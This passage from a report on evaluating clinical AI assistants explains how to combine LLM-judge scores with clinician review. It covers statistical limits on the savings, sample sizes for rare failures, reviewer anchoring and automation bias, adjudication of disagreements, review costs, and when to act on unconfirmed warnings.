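The proof starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the clinicians'. With unlimited judge scores, the most that any unbiased correction can multiply the effective number of reviews by is

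1 / (1 − ρ²)

For the Mayo judge, ρ² is 0.70, so the limit is about 3.4. Dorner and colleagues showed that if a judge agrees with clinicians on at least half the items, but no more often than the system is correct, ρ² can't exceed 0.5 and the limit is at most 2.

The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, a simple random sample and a correction that is unbiased and uses only the two sets of scores. It doesn't apply to the Mayo study, where the judge agreed with physicians on 93.4% of replies and the assistant was right on only 72.2%. It would start to apply if the assistant improved. The table compares the actual assistant with a hypothetical one that is right 95% of the time, keeping the judge's sensitivity and specificity the same.

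| | Assistant right 72.2% of the time | Assistant right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with physicians | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Standard error, 200 reviews alone | 3.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error, simple correction | 1.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Reviews alone needed to match the weighted correction | About 670 | About 330 |

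With the better assistant, the judge makes more mistakes (5.6% of replies) than the assistant does (5%). The simple correction is then slightly worse than ignoring the judge, and under the theorem's conditions it can never be better. An evaluator of a strong system should therefore always use the weighted version.

A judge's rate of agreement with clinicians is not enough to predict how many reviews it will save. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100% can save none. If 2% of an assistant's replies are failures, a judge that marks a random 2% as failures would agree with clinicians about 96% of the time but add no information.

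They also measured the limit on real data. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, the savings were always below a factor of two. These models are old, but the theorem's limit depends on how good the judge is relative to the system it scores, so newer judges can avoid it only if they are also better than the newer systems they score.

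#### Ways around the limit

The most promising exception is a task where judging is easier than answering. The Mayo assistant and its judge used the same Gemini model, yet the judge was right far more often. Collaco and colleagues gave the judge a clinical knowledge base as well as the excerpts the assistant had retrieved, which probably helped it detect what the assistant had missed. An answer key should help in the same way, though a specialist has to write it.

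Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also helps a little. The savings rose just above a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a slightly weaker model this way, but not when it judged a stronger one. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for probabilities.

The later papers discussed here either work within this limit or relax its assumptions. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula, based on the same correlation, for planning how many human reviews a clinical evaluation needs. If the judge has a ρ² of 0.70 and scores 2,000 items, 65 human reviews give the same precision as 200 reviews without the judge. Having the judge score more items barely helps, because the number of reviews needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60.

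Kim argues that a judge doesn't need high agreement to be useful, as long as clinicians keep reviewing a sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels used without the judge. This usefully reduces the number of labels clinicians need to provide, but it is far from enough to replace them.

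The estimate of ρ² has to come from a pilot, and an estimate from a small pilot can be badly wrong. If the true figure is 0.5 instead of 0.70, the 65 reviews in Kim's example give the precision of only about 126. Planning with a lower value than the pilot's estimate is safer.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) replaces the simple random sample with an adaptive choice of items for human audit that stays partly random. Its method also learns to predict the human label from several judges. In tests with 500 to 1,500 human labels, it needed fewer labels than the comparison methods. Its intervals stayed valid even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of items, because validity depends on the random audits, not the judges.

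Anytime-valid intervals are useful in a hospital because clinicians' reviews arrive gradually, and evaluators may want to check the interval every week and stop when it looks good. With an ordinary 95% interval, repeated checking raises the chance of a wrong conclusion above 5%. A 95% anytime-valid interval keeps that chance at or below 5% however often they check.

### Sample size for rare failures

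Standard errors are unreliable when failures are rare. If clinicians review 200 items and find no disagreement with the automated judge, the estimated variance is zero and the confidence interval has no width, even though the judge may still be wrong on items they didn't review.

A better question is how high the true rate could be and still produce a clean sample. If a fraction R of the judge's passing scores are missed failures, the chance of finding none in n random checks is (1 − R)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

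upper 95% limit ≈ 3 / n

This is why a 1% limit on missed failures took about 300 clean checks in the previous section. In a batch with 20,000 passing scores, a 1% limit still allows up to 200 missed failures. If clinicians find one missed failure in the 300 checks, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find two, it rises to 2.1%.

The limit can also be low when the judge is bad at catching unsafe replies. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are unsafe and the judge catches only half of them. The 50 it misses are about 0.5% of its passing scores, so there is a 22% chance that 300 random checks of those scores would find none. The evaluator would then report, correctly, that fewer than 1% of passing scores are missed failures, even though the judge missed half of the unsafe replies. To avoid being misled, the evaluator should also estimate how many unsafe replies the judge caught and compare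 that with how many it may have missed.

For very rare harms, no practical random sample is large enough. The earlier target of one unsafe conversation in 10,000, for example, required reviewing about 30,000 conversations and finding none unsafe. An evaluator can instead make a weaker claim or review more of the conversations where the harm is likely.

### Oversampling high-risk items

Clinicians can review a larger share of the items where harm is likely without biasing the estimated total, as long as the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

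Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 replies, and 1,000 of the 10,000 concern medication or emergencies. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 of those 1,000, so the hospital instead samples 200 of them and 200 of the other replies.

| | Medication and emergencies | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in the batch | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Replies reviewed | 200 | 200 |
| Batch replies that each review represents | 5 | 45 |
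| False alarms found | 4 | 5 |
| Missed failures found | 14 | 3 |
| Average of (clinician − judge) | −5.0 points | +1.0 point |

The correction weights each group by its share of the batch: 0.1 × (−5.0) + 0.9 × 1.0 = +0.4 points, which brings the total to 90.4%. Someone who pooled the 400 reviews without weights would find nine false alarms and 17 missed failures, subtract two points and report 88%.

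Weighting also changes where most of the missed failures appear to be. The sample contained 14 among risky replies and three among ordinary ones. After weighting, the estimates are about 70 among risky replies and 135 among ordinary ones, because each ordinary reply in the sample represents 45. The estimate of 135 is very uncertain because it rests on three cases.

In this example, oversampling the risky group raises the standard error of the total from 1.1 points to 1.3, compared with dividing the reviews in proportion to the size of each group. It also lowers the standard error for the risky group from 4.7 points to 2.1. That seems worthwhile when the risky replies are the ones that could injure someone.

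*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same kind of weights when some people were more likely than others to be in a survey. The method fails if any group has no chance of selection. If a hospital never reviews high-confidence passing scores, weights can't correct for the omission because there are no reviews from that group to apply them to.

#### Combining held items with a sample

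Weights also solve the problem of partial review described in the previous section. The hospital can review every item it has held and a random sample of the rest. Each held item is certain to be reviewed, so its weight is one.

In the Mayo case where reviewers check all 372 failing scores, correcting the 50 false alarms alone raises reported accuracy to 74.9%. If they also check 200 of the 913 passing scores at random and find eight missed failures, or 4%, that rate implies about 37 among all 913. The corrected accuracy is then (913 + 50 − 37) / 1,285, or 72.1%, almost exactly the physicians' figure. The hospital gets a sound total from 572 reviews instead of 1,285.

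#### Dividing reviews to get the best total

If the aim is only a precise total, clinicians should spend more time where the judge predicts their scores badly, which may not be where the risk is highest. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where ρ² is 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, the best plan uses 33 reviews from the first group, where the judge predicts better, and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Reviewing 150 items from the first group and 45 from the second takes about twice as many reviews and is no more precise.

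Optimizing the split between the two groups rarely saves much compared with sampling them equally. In Kim's comparisons, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was very good in one group and very bad in the other, but was just over 2% when the difference was moderate. An evaluator without good pilot data loses little by sampling evenly and oversampling only for safety.

### Comparing two systems

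When systems are compared, each needs its own correction. In the earlier example of versions A and B, the judge scored A at 89% and B at 91%, while clinicians gave them 92% and 84%. A hospital that reviewed only A's replies would find that the judge had scored A three points too low. If it added three points to both scores, B would still score higher, 94% to 92%. Reviewing both versions would show that the judge had scored B seven points too high.

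Dorner and colleagues show that even when a judge usually agrees with clinicians, its total can be wrong by as much as its rate of disagreement, in either direction. A judge that agrees with clinicians on 93% of each system's replies could score one system up to 7 points too high and another up to 7 points too low, so it could put them in the wrong order even if they were almost 14 points apart. That is the worst case, but leading systems often differ by only a point or two.

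*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made the error much larger, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

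The shared correction failed because the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. This correction assumes both systems have the same error rates and divides the difference in their raw scores by a single J, which magnifies any favouritism by the judge. Separate weighted corrections got the direction right, but they put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true figure, so even the best method did badly with a judge this poor.

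Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, and the difference in J between the systems, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against using shared error rates, but a small one does not guarantee that using them is safe. In the mathematics comparison, the two models were almost tied and the data did not show a clear difference in J, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The separate weighted correction put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero.

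Correcting each system's score separately takes many reviews when the systems are close. Suppose the figures for versions A and B came from reviewing 200 random replies from each, out of a much larger batch. If the judge's errors on the two are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so a gap of 8 points is enough to establish that A is better. To detect a gap of 2 points, the hospital would need at least 1,700 reviews of each version. If it can't do that many, it should report that it can't tell which is better.

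## How reviewers should confirm a score

The corrections in the previous section assume that a clinician's verdict is correct, which is reasonable only if the clinician reached it independently of the judge. Suppose the physicians who review 200 of the Mayo replies see the judge's scores first and accept half of its mistakes. They would find only about half of the eight false alarms and five missed failures, and the correction would shrink from 1.5 percentage points to about 0.75. With fewer disagreements, the standard error would also fall, from 1.8 points to about 1.3. The total would be biased towards the judge's figure, and the narrower confidence interval would make it look more precise.

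Reviewers can confirm a score in one of two ways. In an accept-or-change review, the reviewer sees the judge's score when opening the item and either keeps or replaces it. In a score-first review, the reviewer reads the item and records a score before seeing the judge's.

### How the judge's score affects the reviewer

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Both make a review less independent than it looks when the reviewer is shown the automated score and asked to accept or change it.

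Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much showing people a model's suggested labels can distort an evaluation. They hired 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations, about five per excerpt. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. When the researchers graded GPT-4 against each group's labels, its average F1 score was 0.47 with the unaided labels and 0.79 with the aided ones, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both cases. Taking a majority of five did not help, because all five had seen the same suggestions.

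GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time either. People averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, perhaps partly because the aided groups also had to rate how useful the suggestions were. The participants were not clinicians and the labels required interpretation, so the effect may be smaller when a physician checks a dose.

Clinicians can still be swayed by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

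Showing the reviewer the judge's reasons may not help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is hard to check. An independent verdict is therefore most useful for scores that are hard to check.

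#### Comparing the two procedures

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two procedures. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw an AI's output from the start, and eight saw it after recording their own verdicts. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists.

| | AI output shown at once | Own verdict first |
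|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's positive findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (findings that radiologists seldom dispute) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (same findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

These differences are consistent with anchoring, but with so few participants, the gaps in accuracy could be due to chance. An evaluator could mistake the higher kappa for better reviewing, when some of the added agreement probably came from radiologists relying on the same advice.

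Scoring first also has a weakness. The radiologists who recorded their verdicts before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of 10,560 afterwards, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI was right more often than they were (94% against 90%), so they probably kept many verdicts they should have changed.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 70 US physicians, gives further reason for caution about a simple "score first" rule, because relying on a good adviser can improve an answer. The physicians worked through diagnostic cases with an AI built on GPT-4. Those who could consult the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

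But the aim in that trial was to reach the best diagnosis. A reviewer also has to find out where the judge is wrong, and can't do that by relying on it. Score-first review can serve both purposes if the evaluator keeps two verdicts for each item, one from before the reviewer sees the judge's score and one from after. Suppose a physician agrees with the judge on 88% of replies before and 96% after. In the 88% figure, the physician's own oversights count against the judge, while the 96% figure includes any replies where the physician gave in to the judge. The evaluator should publish both figures and have a second clinician, who has seen neither verdict, score the items on which the physician changed their mind.

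An AI model used to check the judge shouldn't see the earlier score either. Leaving the score out of the prompt is safer than telling the model to ignore it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), information about an earlier evaluation clearly shifted the scores of seven of the eight models tested. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway.

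### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of scores that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the judge is good, or that reviewers click "accept" without reading. If reviewers never change a score that was right,

override rate = judge's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers correct

The same 2% can therefore describe two very different situations.

| | Good judge, careful reviewer | Poor judge, inattentive reviewer |
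|---|---|---|
| Judge's error rate | 2.2% | 20% |
| Share of errors corrected | 90% | 10% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong scores left per 1,000 | 2 | 180 |

Planted errors can show whether a low override rate means that the judge is accurate or that the reviewer is missing its mistakes. The evaluator adds scores known to be wrong to the reviewer's queue and counts how many the reviewer corrects. Dividing the override rate on ordinary items by the share of planted errors corrected gives a rough estimate of the judge's real error rate. Suppose the reviewer overrides 2% of ordinary scores. If the reviewer corrects 45 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 2% / 0.9, or about 2.2%. If the reviewer corrects five, it is 2% / 0.1, or 20%. The second estimate is very imprecise, since five out of 50 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 9% to 60%, but even 9% would be alarming.

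If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will make the reviewer look more careful than they are. Mistakes that the judge made during validation, and that clinicians have since settled, work well because they come with the judge's own plausible reasons. Most should be failures the judge missed, since these do the most harm. The queue should also include some scores known to be right, to detect a reviewer who changes too many. A working judge should make far fewer errors than in the mammography experiment, where 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who rarely see an error may check less carefully, so an evaluator should plant errors sparingly and collect the results over weeks. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, and someone must remove these before anyone computes a total or acts on a score.

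Ordinary attention checks are not a substitute, because they can show that someone is reading but not whether they would resist a plausible wrong score. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in questions with obvious answers, and people failed 11.6% of them. The failure rate did not differ significantly between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't, even though the suggestions dramatically changed answers to the other questions.

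In a score-first review, the reviewer gives a first verdict before seeing the judge's score, so the score can't influence it. The test cases planted at that stage should therefore be replies with known faults. Showing the reviewer a wrong score afterwards tests whether they abandon a correct verdict.

Reviewers may also accept wrong scores because disagreeing is more trouble. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care, but overriding it means extra documentation and possible liability. A scoring interface that demands an explanation only for changes creates a similar, smaller incentive to agree. It is better to ask for a short reason whether the reviewer accepts or changes the score.

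### How much clinicians disagree

Even attentive reviewers often reach different verdicts, as the mean kappa of 0.32 between Rwandan clinicians showed. For example, if two clinicians with that kappa each passed 800 of 1,000 answers, the second would fail only about 91 of the 200 answers that the first failed.

Williams and colleagues also found that these clinicians favoured answers written by people. The odds of a higher rating were 2.65 times as high for those answers as for AI-written ones. The AI judges rated answers from their own model families higher, but the effect was smaller, with odds ratios of 1.66 for Gemini and 1.23 for GPT-5. The clinicians may have preferred the human answers partly because they were better, for example in their local knowledge. Any bias would matter more to a hospital comparing an assistant with its own staff than to one comparing two assistants.

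Clinicians disagreed even more in a study of AI-written medical summaries. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine (2025), in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text*, asked four medical experts to compare 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better one or calling a tie. All four agreed on 19.2% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. Random choices among the three options would have produced about 4% and 33%. Average kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across five sets of texts, even though the experts had the same written guidelines. Many pairs were close in quality, which makes this a hard test. Agreement was highest on summaries of structured, factual answers.

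Most evaluations are unlikely to reveal disagreement between specialties. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 healthcare studies in which people evaluated AI answers. Panels usually had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty. Members of such a panel may agree closely because they trained in the same way, and clinicians from another specialty might judge the answers differently.

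#### What one person's confirmation is worth

When a reviewer and a judge differ on a pass-or-fail score, one of them is right. Replacing the judge's verdict with the reviewer's therefore helps only if the reviewer is right in more than half of those cases, which isn't guaranteed.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are unsafe. The judge catches 90% of the unsafe replies and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. A clinician working independently catches 80% and wrongly fails 10%, perhaps because some replies are outside their specialty.

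| Rule | Replies clinicians read | Wrong scores left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the judge's score | 0 | 55 |
| Replace it with one clinician's verdict | 1,000 | 110 |
| Have a second clinician decide where the judge and the first clinician differ | 1,152 | About 24 |

Having one person confirm the scores doubles the number of errors here, even though that person's verdicts contain useful information. Adding a second clinician for the 152 disagreements cuts the errors by more than half. The calculation assumes that the judge and both clinicians make mistakes independently. If all three tend to overlook the same drug interaction, they will agree on the wrong score and nobody will review it again.

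Confirmation by one reviewer shows that someone read the item, and it should catch plain errors such as a tenfold overdose. It is most useful for specific yes-or-no criteria that the reviewer can check against a source. On broad qualities such as completeness, where clinicians often differ, it may only replace one debatable opinion with another. The evaluator should label such scores as confirmed by one reviewer.

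### From recruitment to adjudication

Reviewers need to know the clinical field, the patients' language and local practice, and they should not have built the judge or the system it scores. Chen, Wen and Zulkernine also had two people without medical training compare summaries from three of the five sets. These lay reviewers agreed with the GPT-4 judge on 64% of pairs, while the experts' majority verdict agreed with it on only 51%. An evaluator who replaced clinicians with cheaper lay reviewers could therefore report higher agreement from worse evidence.

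A physician may not be qualified to judge every item. The Mayo study drew its reviewers from a pool of three physicians, including a board-certified plastic surgeon, but the patients came from several specialties, including orthopaedics and neurosurgery. Reviewers should be able to skip items they aren't qualified to judge, as the experts who compared summaries could.

New reviewers should practise on items that clinicians have already classified. A set like the Mayo study's 132 simulated questions would suit this, because two physicians decided the correct classifications independently of the judge. Each reviewer scores the practice items alone, then the group discusses its differences. They may find that one reviewer fails every incomplete reply while another fails only those that could cause harm. Any resulting change to the rubric has to be made before the real review begins.

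Two reviewers then score each item without seeing each other's verdicts or the judge's. Collaco and colleagues used the simplest arrangement, in which two of the three physicians classified every exchange before the judge ran. Everett and colleagues also concealed whether a physician or an AI had written each answer, which helps guard against the kind of preference seen in Rwanda, though writing style may still reveal the author. Kocaman adds a random item order and a repeat rating after a washout period, a gap meant to let reviewers forget their first ratings. If a reviewer passes a reply the first time and fails it the second, the rubric needs to be clearer before anyone blames a colleague for disagreeing with that reviewer.

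#### Settling disagreements

The evaluator should decide in advance which differences need adjudication. The scorers in the diagnostic trial used a 19-point scale and reconciled scores that differed by more than two points. The Mayo physicians discussed every difference in classification, brought in the third physician when necessary and used the consensus as the reference standard.

Discussion lets one reviewer point out something the other missed, but a reviewer may also give in to a senior or more confident colleague. To reduce this risk, the third clinician can score the item before reading anyone's reasons. If the panel still can't agree, the evaluator should record the item as unresolved, instead of dropping it as the Rwandan study did, and calculate the total twice, counting unresolved items first as failures and then as passes. If a system passes 850 of 1,000 items and 20 are unresolved,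 its score is between 85% and 87%.

It is also worth publishing the verdicts from before adjudication, as Collaco and colleagues did. A consensus looks equally firm whether the physicians agreed immediately or after a long argument, so only the original verdicts show which scores were in doubt.

Each verdict also needs a recorded reason that names the criterion, the passage in the reply and any source. An adjudicator can quickly check a reason such as "Tells the patient to restart the blood thinner on day one, but the clinic's guidance says day three", but not one such as "Seems incomplete". The Mayo judge returns the guidance behind its classification where it can, so an adjudicator could compare its evidence with the reviewer's.

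#### Confirming the rubric

Physicians can also contribute their judgement earlier, by writing the rubric. They wrote the rubrics for HealthBench Professional, a 525-case successor to HealthBench based on clinicians' real conversations with AI, and a language model applies those rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026), which ranks AI models on medical tests, ran the benchmark with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

When a score on a criterion-based test is disputed, reviewers should ask whether the answer meets the criterion and whether the criterion is medically right. A single reviewer can often settle the first question by reading the answer. A panel should decide the second, because changing the criterion could alter the score of every model tested. Reviewers also need to know whether there was an answer to score, since some failing scores have nothing to do with medicine. In the InclusionMed ranking, a case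 that still had no valid answer after repeated attempts counted as a failure, even if the cause was a technical fault or the provider's safety filter.

*MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, describes one way to settle the criteria themselves. A language model drafts a rubric for each case, and physicians ask for changes in repeated rounds until they have no more requests. This gives physicians less to write, but they are accepting or changing a draft, which can anchor them. They may correct a badly worded criterion and not notice that an essential one is missing. Physicians could guard against this by listing the points they consider essential before opening the draft.

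### When the system knows more than the reviewer

Human confirmation is harder to justify if the AI knows more than the person checking it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that, in studies, language models often diagnose as well as physicians and sometimes better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians working without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone had a higher average than any group of physicians. A reviewer might fail a reply because it follows guidance they haven't read, and so overturn an automated judge's correct pass.

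Reference answers can also be wrong, as when the South African panel overlooked tuberculosis on a list. On a second look, some physicians might also agree with the Mayo judge about the three replies it flagged for missing safety warnings. *InclusionMed* used an AI agent to flag possible errors in medical tests' reference answers for people to review. *MedRealMM* uses the original doctor's reply to help draft the rubric but doesn't treat it as the correct answer.

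The evidence that AI outperforms clinicians also depends on human references. In the veterinary study, the AI scored higher than individual radiologists when both were measured against the majority of a panel, but agreement among the panelists was only 0.44 (kappa). Some answers marked as errors, whether the AI's or the radiologists', may therefore have been correct.

The simplest remedy is to give reviewers access to sources, but this has limits. The physicians who scored 75% could already use PubMed, Google and a clinical reference service. Still, checking a claim is often easier than producing the answer. A physician who couldn't have said when to restart a particular blood thinner can compare the interval in a reply with the clinic's guidance. The trial's grading supports this, because physicians who didn't know where each answer came from gave the AI's answers higher average marks than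 answers from colleagues working without AI. They could apparently recognise better answers than their colleagues produced, unless the AI's fluent writing swayed them.

Disputes that sources can't settle should go to specialists. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions markedly reduced the improvement. A general physician reviewing a score for a rare blood disorder could be less able than a specialist to spot the judge's mistake and more easily influenced by it. Specialists can disagree too, so panel members should still score the case independently before discussing it.

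Reviewers can sometimes confirm a score using what later happened to the patient. *InclusionMed* includes 312 cases adapted from published records of Massachusetts General Hospital, with the final diagnosis in the published report as the reference. If a biopsy later identified the disease, that is the correct diagnosis, whatever the reviewer or the judge thinks. But outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of most individual replies. A patient may recover despite bad advice about a blood thinner, or bleed despite good advice. A biopsy result also can't show whether a reply was clear or left out a warning.

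Toro-Tobon argues that clinicians can't be relied on to catch an AI's errors while also caring for patients. Reviewers have an easier task, since no patient is waiting and they can look things up or ask a colleague. They should be free to answer "cannot tell", because otherwise a guess would be recorded as a confirmed score.

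## What review costs and what to release while it is pending

In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues paid clinicians about $9.17 for each response they evaluated. This was about 75 times the cost of using Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive of the five judges, at about $0.12 per response. In Croxford and colleagues' study, physicians took about 10 minutes to rate an AI-written summary, while o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

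The figures for human review may not apply at another hospital. Two Rwandan clinicians scored each response and a third supervised their discussion, so if all three received the fee, reviewing one response cost $27.51. All six clinicians were general practitioners, most with three years' experience, and specialists elsewhere would probably cost more.

Ten minutes, on the other hand, is probably too high an estimate for reviewing a short reply to a patient, because the physicians had to read notes from several visits and rate nine qualities. *Artificial Authority* describes a project in which three clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about patients. That is about 7 minutes per statement, or between 2 and 3 minutes per clinician if all three checked every one. The paper also describes a study in which an automated judge cut about six hours of clinicians' evaluation to 35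 minutes, a tenfold saving that is well short of the 27-fold difference between 10 minutes and 22 seconds.

### Three plans for 1,285 replies

Suppose a hospital has the 1,285 Mayo exchanges to check, and each review costs $9.17 and takes 10 minutes. This combines a price from Rwanda with a review time from the United States, so the results are only an illustration. The table also assumes that reviewers always reach the same verdicts as the study's physicians.

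| Plan | Cost | Reviewer time | Wrong scores found | What the hospital gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,285 | $11,800 | 214 hours | All 85 | A confirmed score for every reply and an exact total |
| Review the 372 failing scores | $3,400 | 62 hours | 50 false alarms | A reliable list of bad replies, with 35 missing from it |
| Review a random 200 | $1,800 | 33 hours | About 13 | A corrected total, accurate to about 3.5 points either way |

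Reviewing the failing scores is the cheapest way to find errors, at about $68 per error compared with $139 under the other two plans. But the errors it finds are all false alarms, and correcting only those makes the total less accurate. To find the missed failures, reviewers would have to read the 913 replies that the judge passed, at about $240 and more than four hours of reading per missed failure.

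The right plan depends on what the hospital will do with the results. If it only has to decide whether to keep the assistant, the random sample is the best value. If it intends to contact every patient who received bad advice, the sample is almost useless because it wouldn't find most of the missed failures. A hospital that wants a checked list of failing replies and a reliable total could review the 372 failing scores and a random 200 of the passing ones, which would take about $5,200 and 95 hours.

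These figures all assume one reviewer per reply. Collaco and colleagues had two physicians classify every exchange, which at these rates would cost about $23,600 and take 428 hours, not including time to settle disagreements. Running the judge on the whole batch would cost at most $160, so choosing a cheaper, weaker judge would save no money overall if it led to even 20 extra reviews.

Full review can also be practical at a small scale. The Mayo patients produced their 1,285 exchanges over 22 weeks, or about eight a day, and one physician could have read them all in roughly ten hours a week. A hospital running a small pilot may not need to choose which scores to review, but it will once the assistant has thousands of patients.

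### How a backlog grows

A reviewer who spends an eight-hour day on this work clears 48 items. If 60 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After 20 working days the backlog reaches 240 items, so a new item waits a week if the reviewer takes items in order of arrival. After 60 working days the wait is three weeks.

If the hospital instead holds 29% of the items, the share that the Mayo judge failed, about 17 reviews arrive each day and take just under three hours. A full-time reviewer can easily keep up, but few clinicians review full time. A clinician with only an hour a day would review six items, and the backlog would grow by 11 each day. To prevent this, the hospital would have to find two more hours of review time a day or hold no more than 10% of items.

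A plan that works now can also fail after the judge is updated. Suppose the reviewer has three hours a day, enough for 18 items, and the new version fails 40% of replies instead of 29%. Each day 24 items arrive and the backlog grows by six. The hospital should monitor the age of the oldest unreviewed item, since this shows the problem earlier than a quarterly count of completed reviews.

Reviewers should take held items in order of possible harm, so that a warning about an overdose doesn't wait behind 200 complaints about vague wording. A random sample needs a separate queue, in random order. If reviewers work through the sample from shortest reply to longest, a total calculated halfway through describes only the shorter replies.

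When the backlog becomes too long, the hospital can add reviewers, hold fewer scores or run smaller evaluations. It should not treat held scores as confirmed once a deadline passes, because the busiest weeks would then produce the most scores that were marked confirmed without anyone having read them.

### Which scores can wait

Suppose the automated judge gives a good score to a new version of an assistant that the hospital hasn't launched. Waiting four days for a reviewer to check 200 replies does little harm, because patients keep the service they already have. Launching without the check could give them a worse one. The hospital can therefore usually wait for the review before acting on a passing score that would permit deployment.

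A failing score for an assistant already in use is different, because the danger continues during the wait. Acting on it before anyone confirms it makes sense when

chance that the warning is right × harm prevented by acting now > cost of the precaution

Suppose the judge fails a reply that told a patient to restart a blood thinner too early. Patients ask the assistant about 20 such questions a day, and staff could answer them instead at five minutes each, which would take 100 minutes a day. If the warning is right and the hospital waits a day for confirmation before acting, up to 20 more patients could receive the same advice. Even if only one in five such warnings is right, the hospital would use a little over eight hours of staff time for each real fault it contains a day sooner. That seems worthwhile for advice about blood thinners, but not for advice about when to shower.

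The hospital should take the precaution first, then have a clinician confirm the score. Reading one urgent reply takes about ten minutes, so most of the delay comes from finding someone to do it. Having a named clinician on call for these warnings would shorten both the danger and any unnecessary precaution.

How urgently a score needs review depends on the risk to patients as well as on whether the version passed. Review of a failing score can wait if the version is unreleased, since no patient is using it. Confirming a passing score can be urgent if the new version repairs a dangerous fault in the current one. In that case the hospital can switch off the faulty function, have clinicians check the repair first and leave the rest of the evaluation for later.

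#### The cost of false alarms

This argument would justify far too many shutdowns if a hospital applied it to every failing score. The Mayo judge was right about 322 of the 372 replies it failed (87%), but it failed more than two a day on average, so a hospital that switched off the assistant each time would hardly ever have it running. Many failures, such as replies that only lacked detail, would also not be dangerous.

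When a danger is rare, most warnings are false alarms. In the earlier example, the judge screened 10,000 answers and flagged about 509, of which only nine (less than 2%) were dangerous. Shutting the assistant down for each of the roughly 500 false alarms would deprive patients of a useful service, and staff would learn to ignore the warnings.

A precaution based on a single unconfirmed warning should therefore be narrow and cause little disruption, such as sending one type of question to staff. The hospital should usually wait for a clinician to read the reply before switching off the whole assistant, unless several warnings point to the same fault or the possible harm is extreme. It should also decide in advance who can lift a precaution, or a false alarm may keep a function switched off for weeks.

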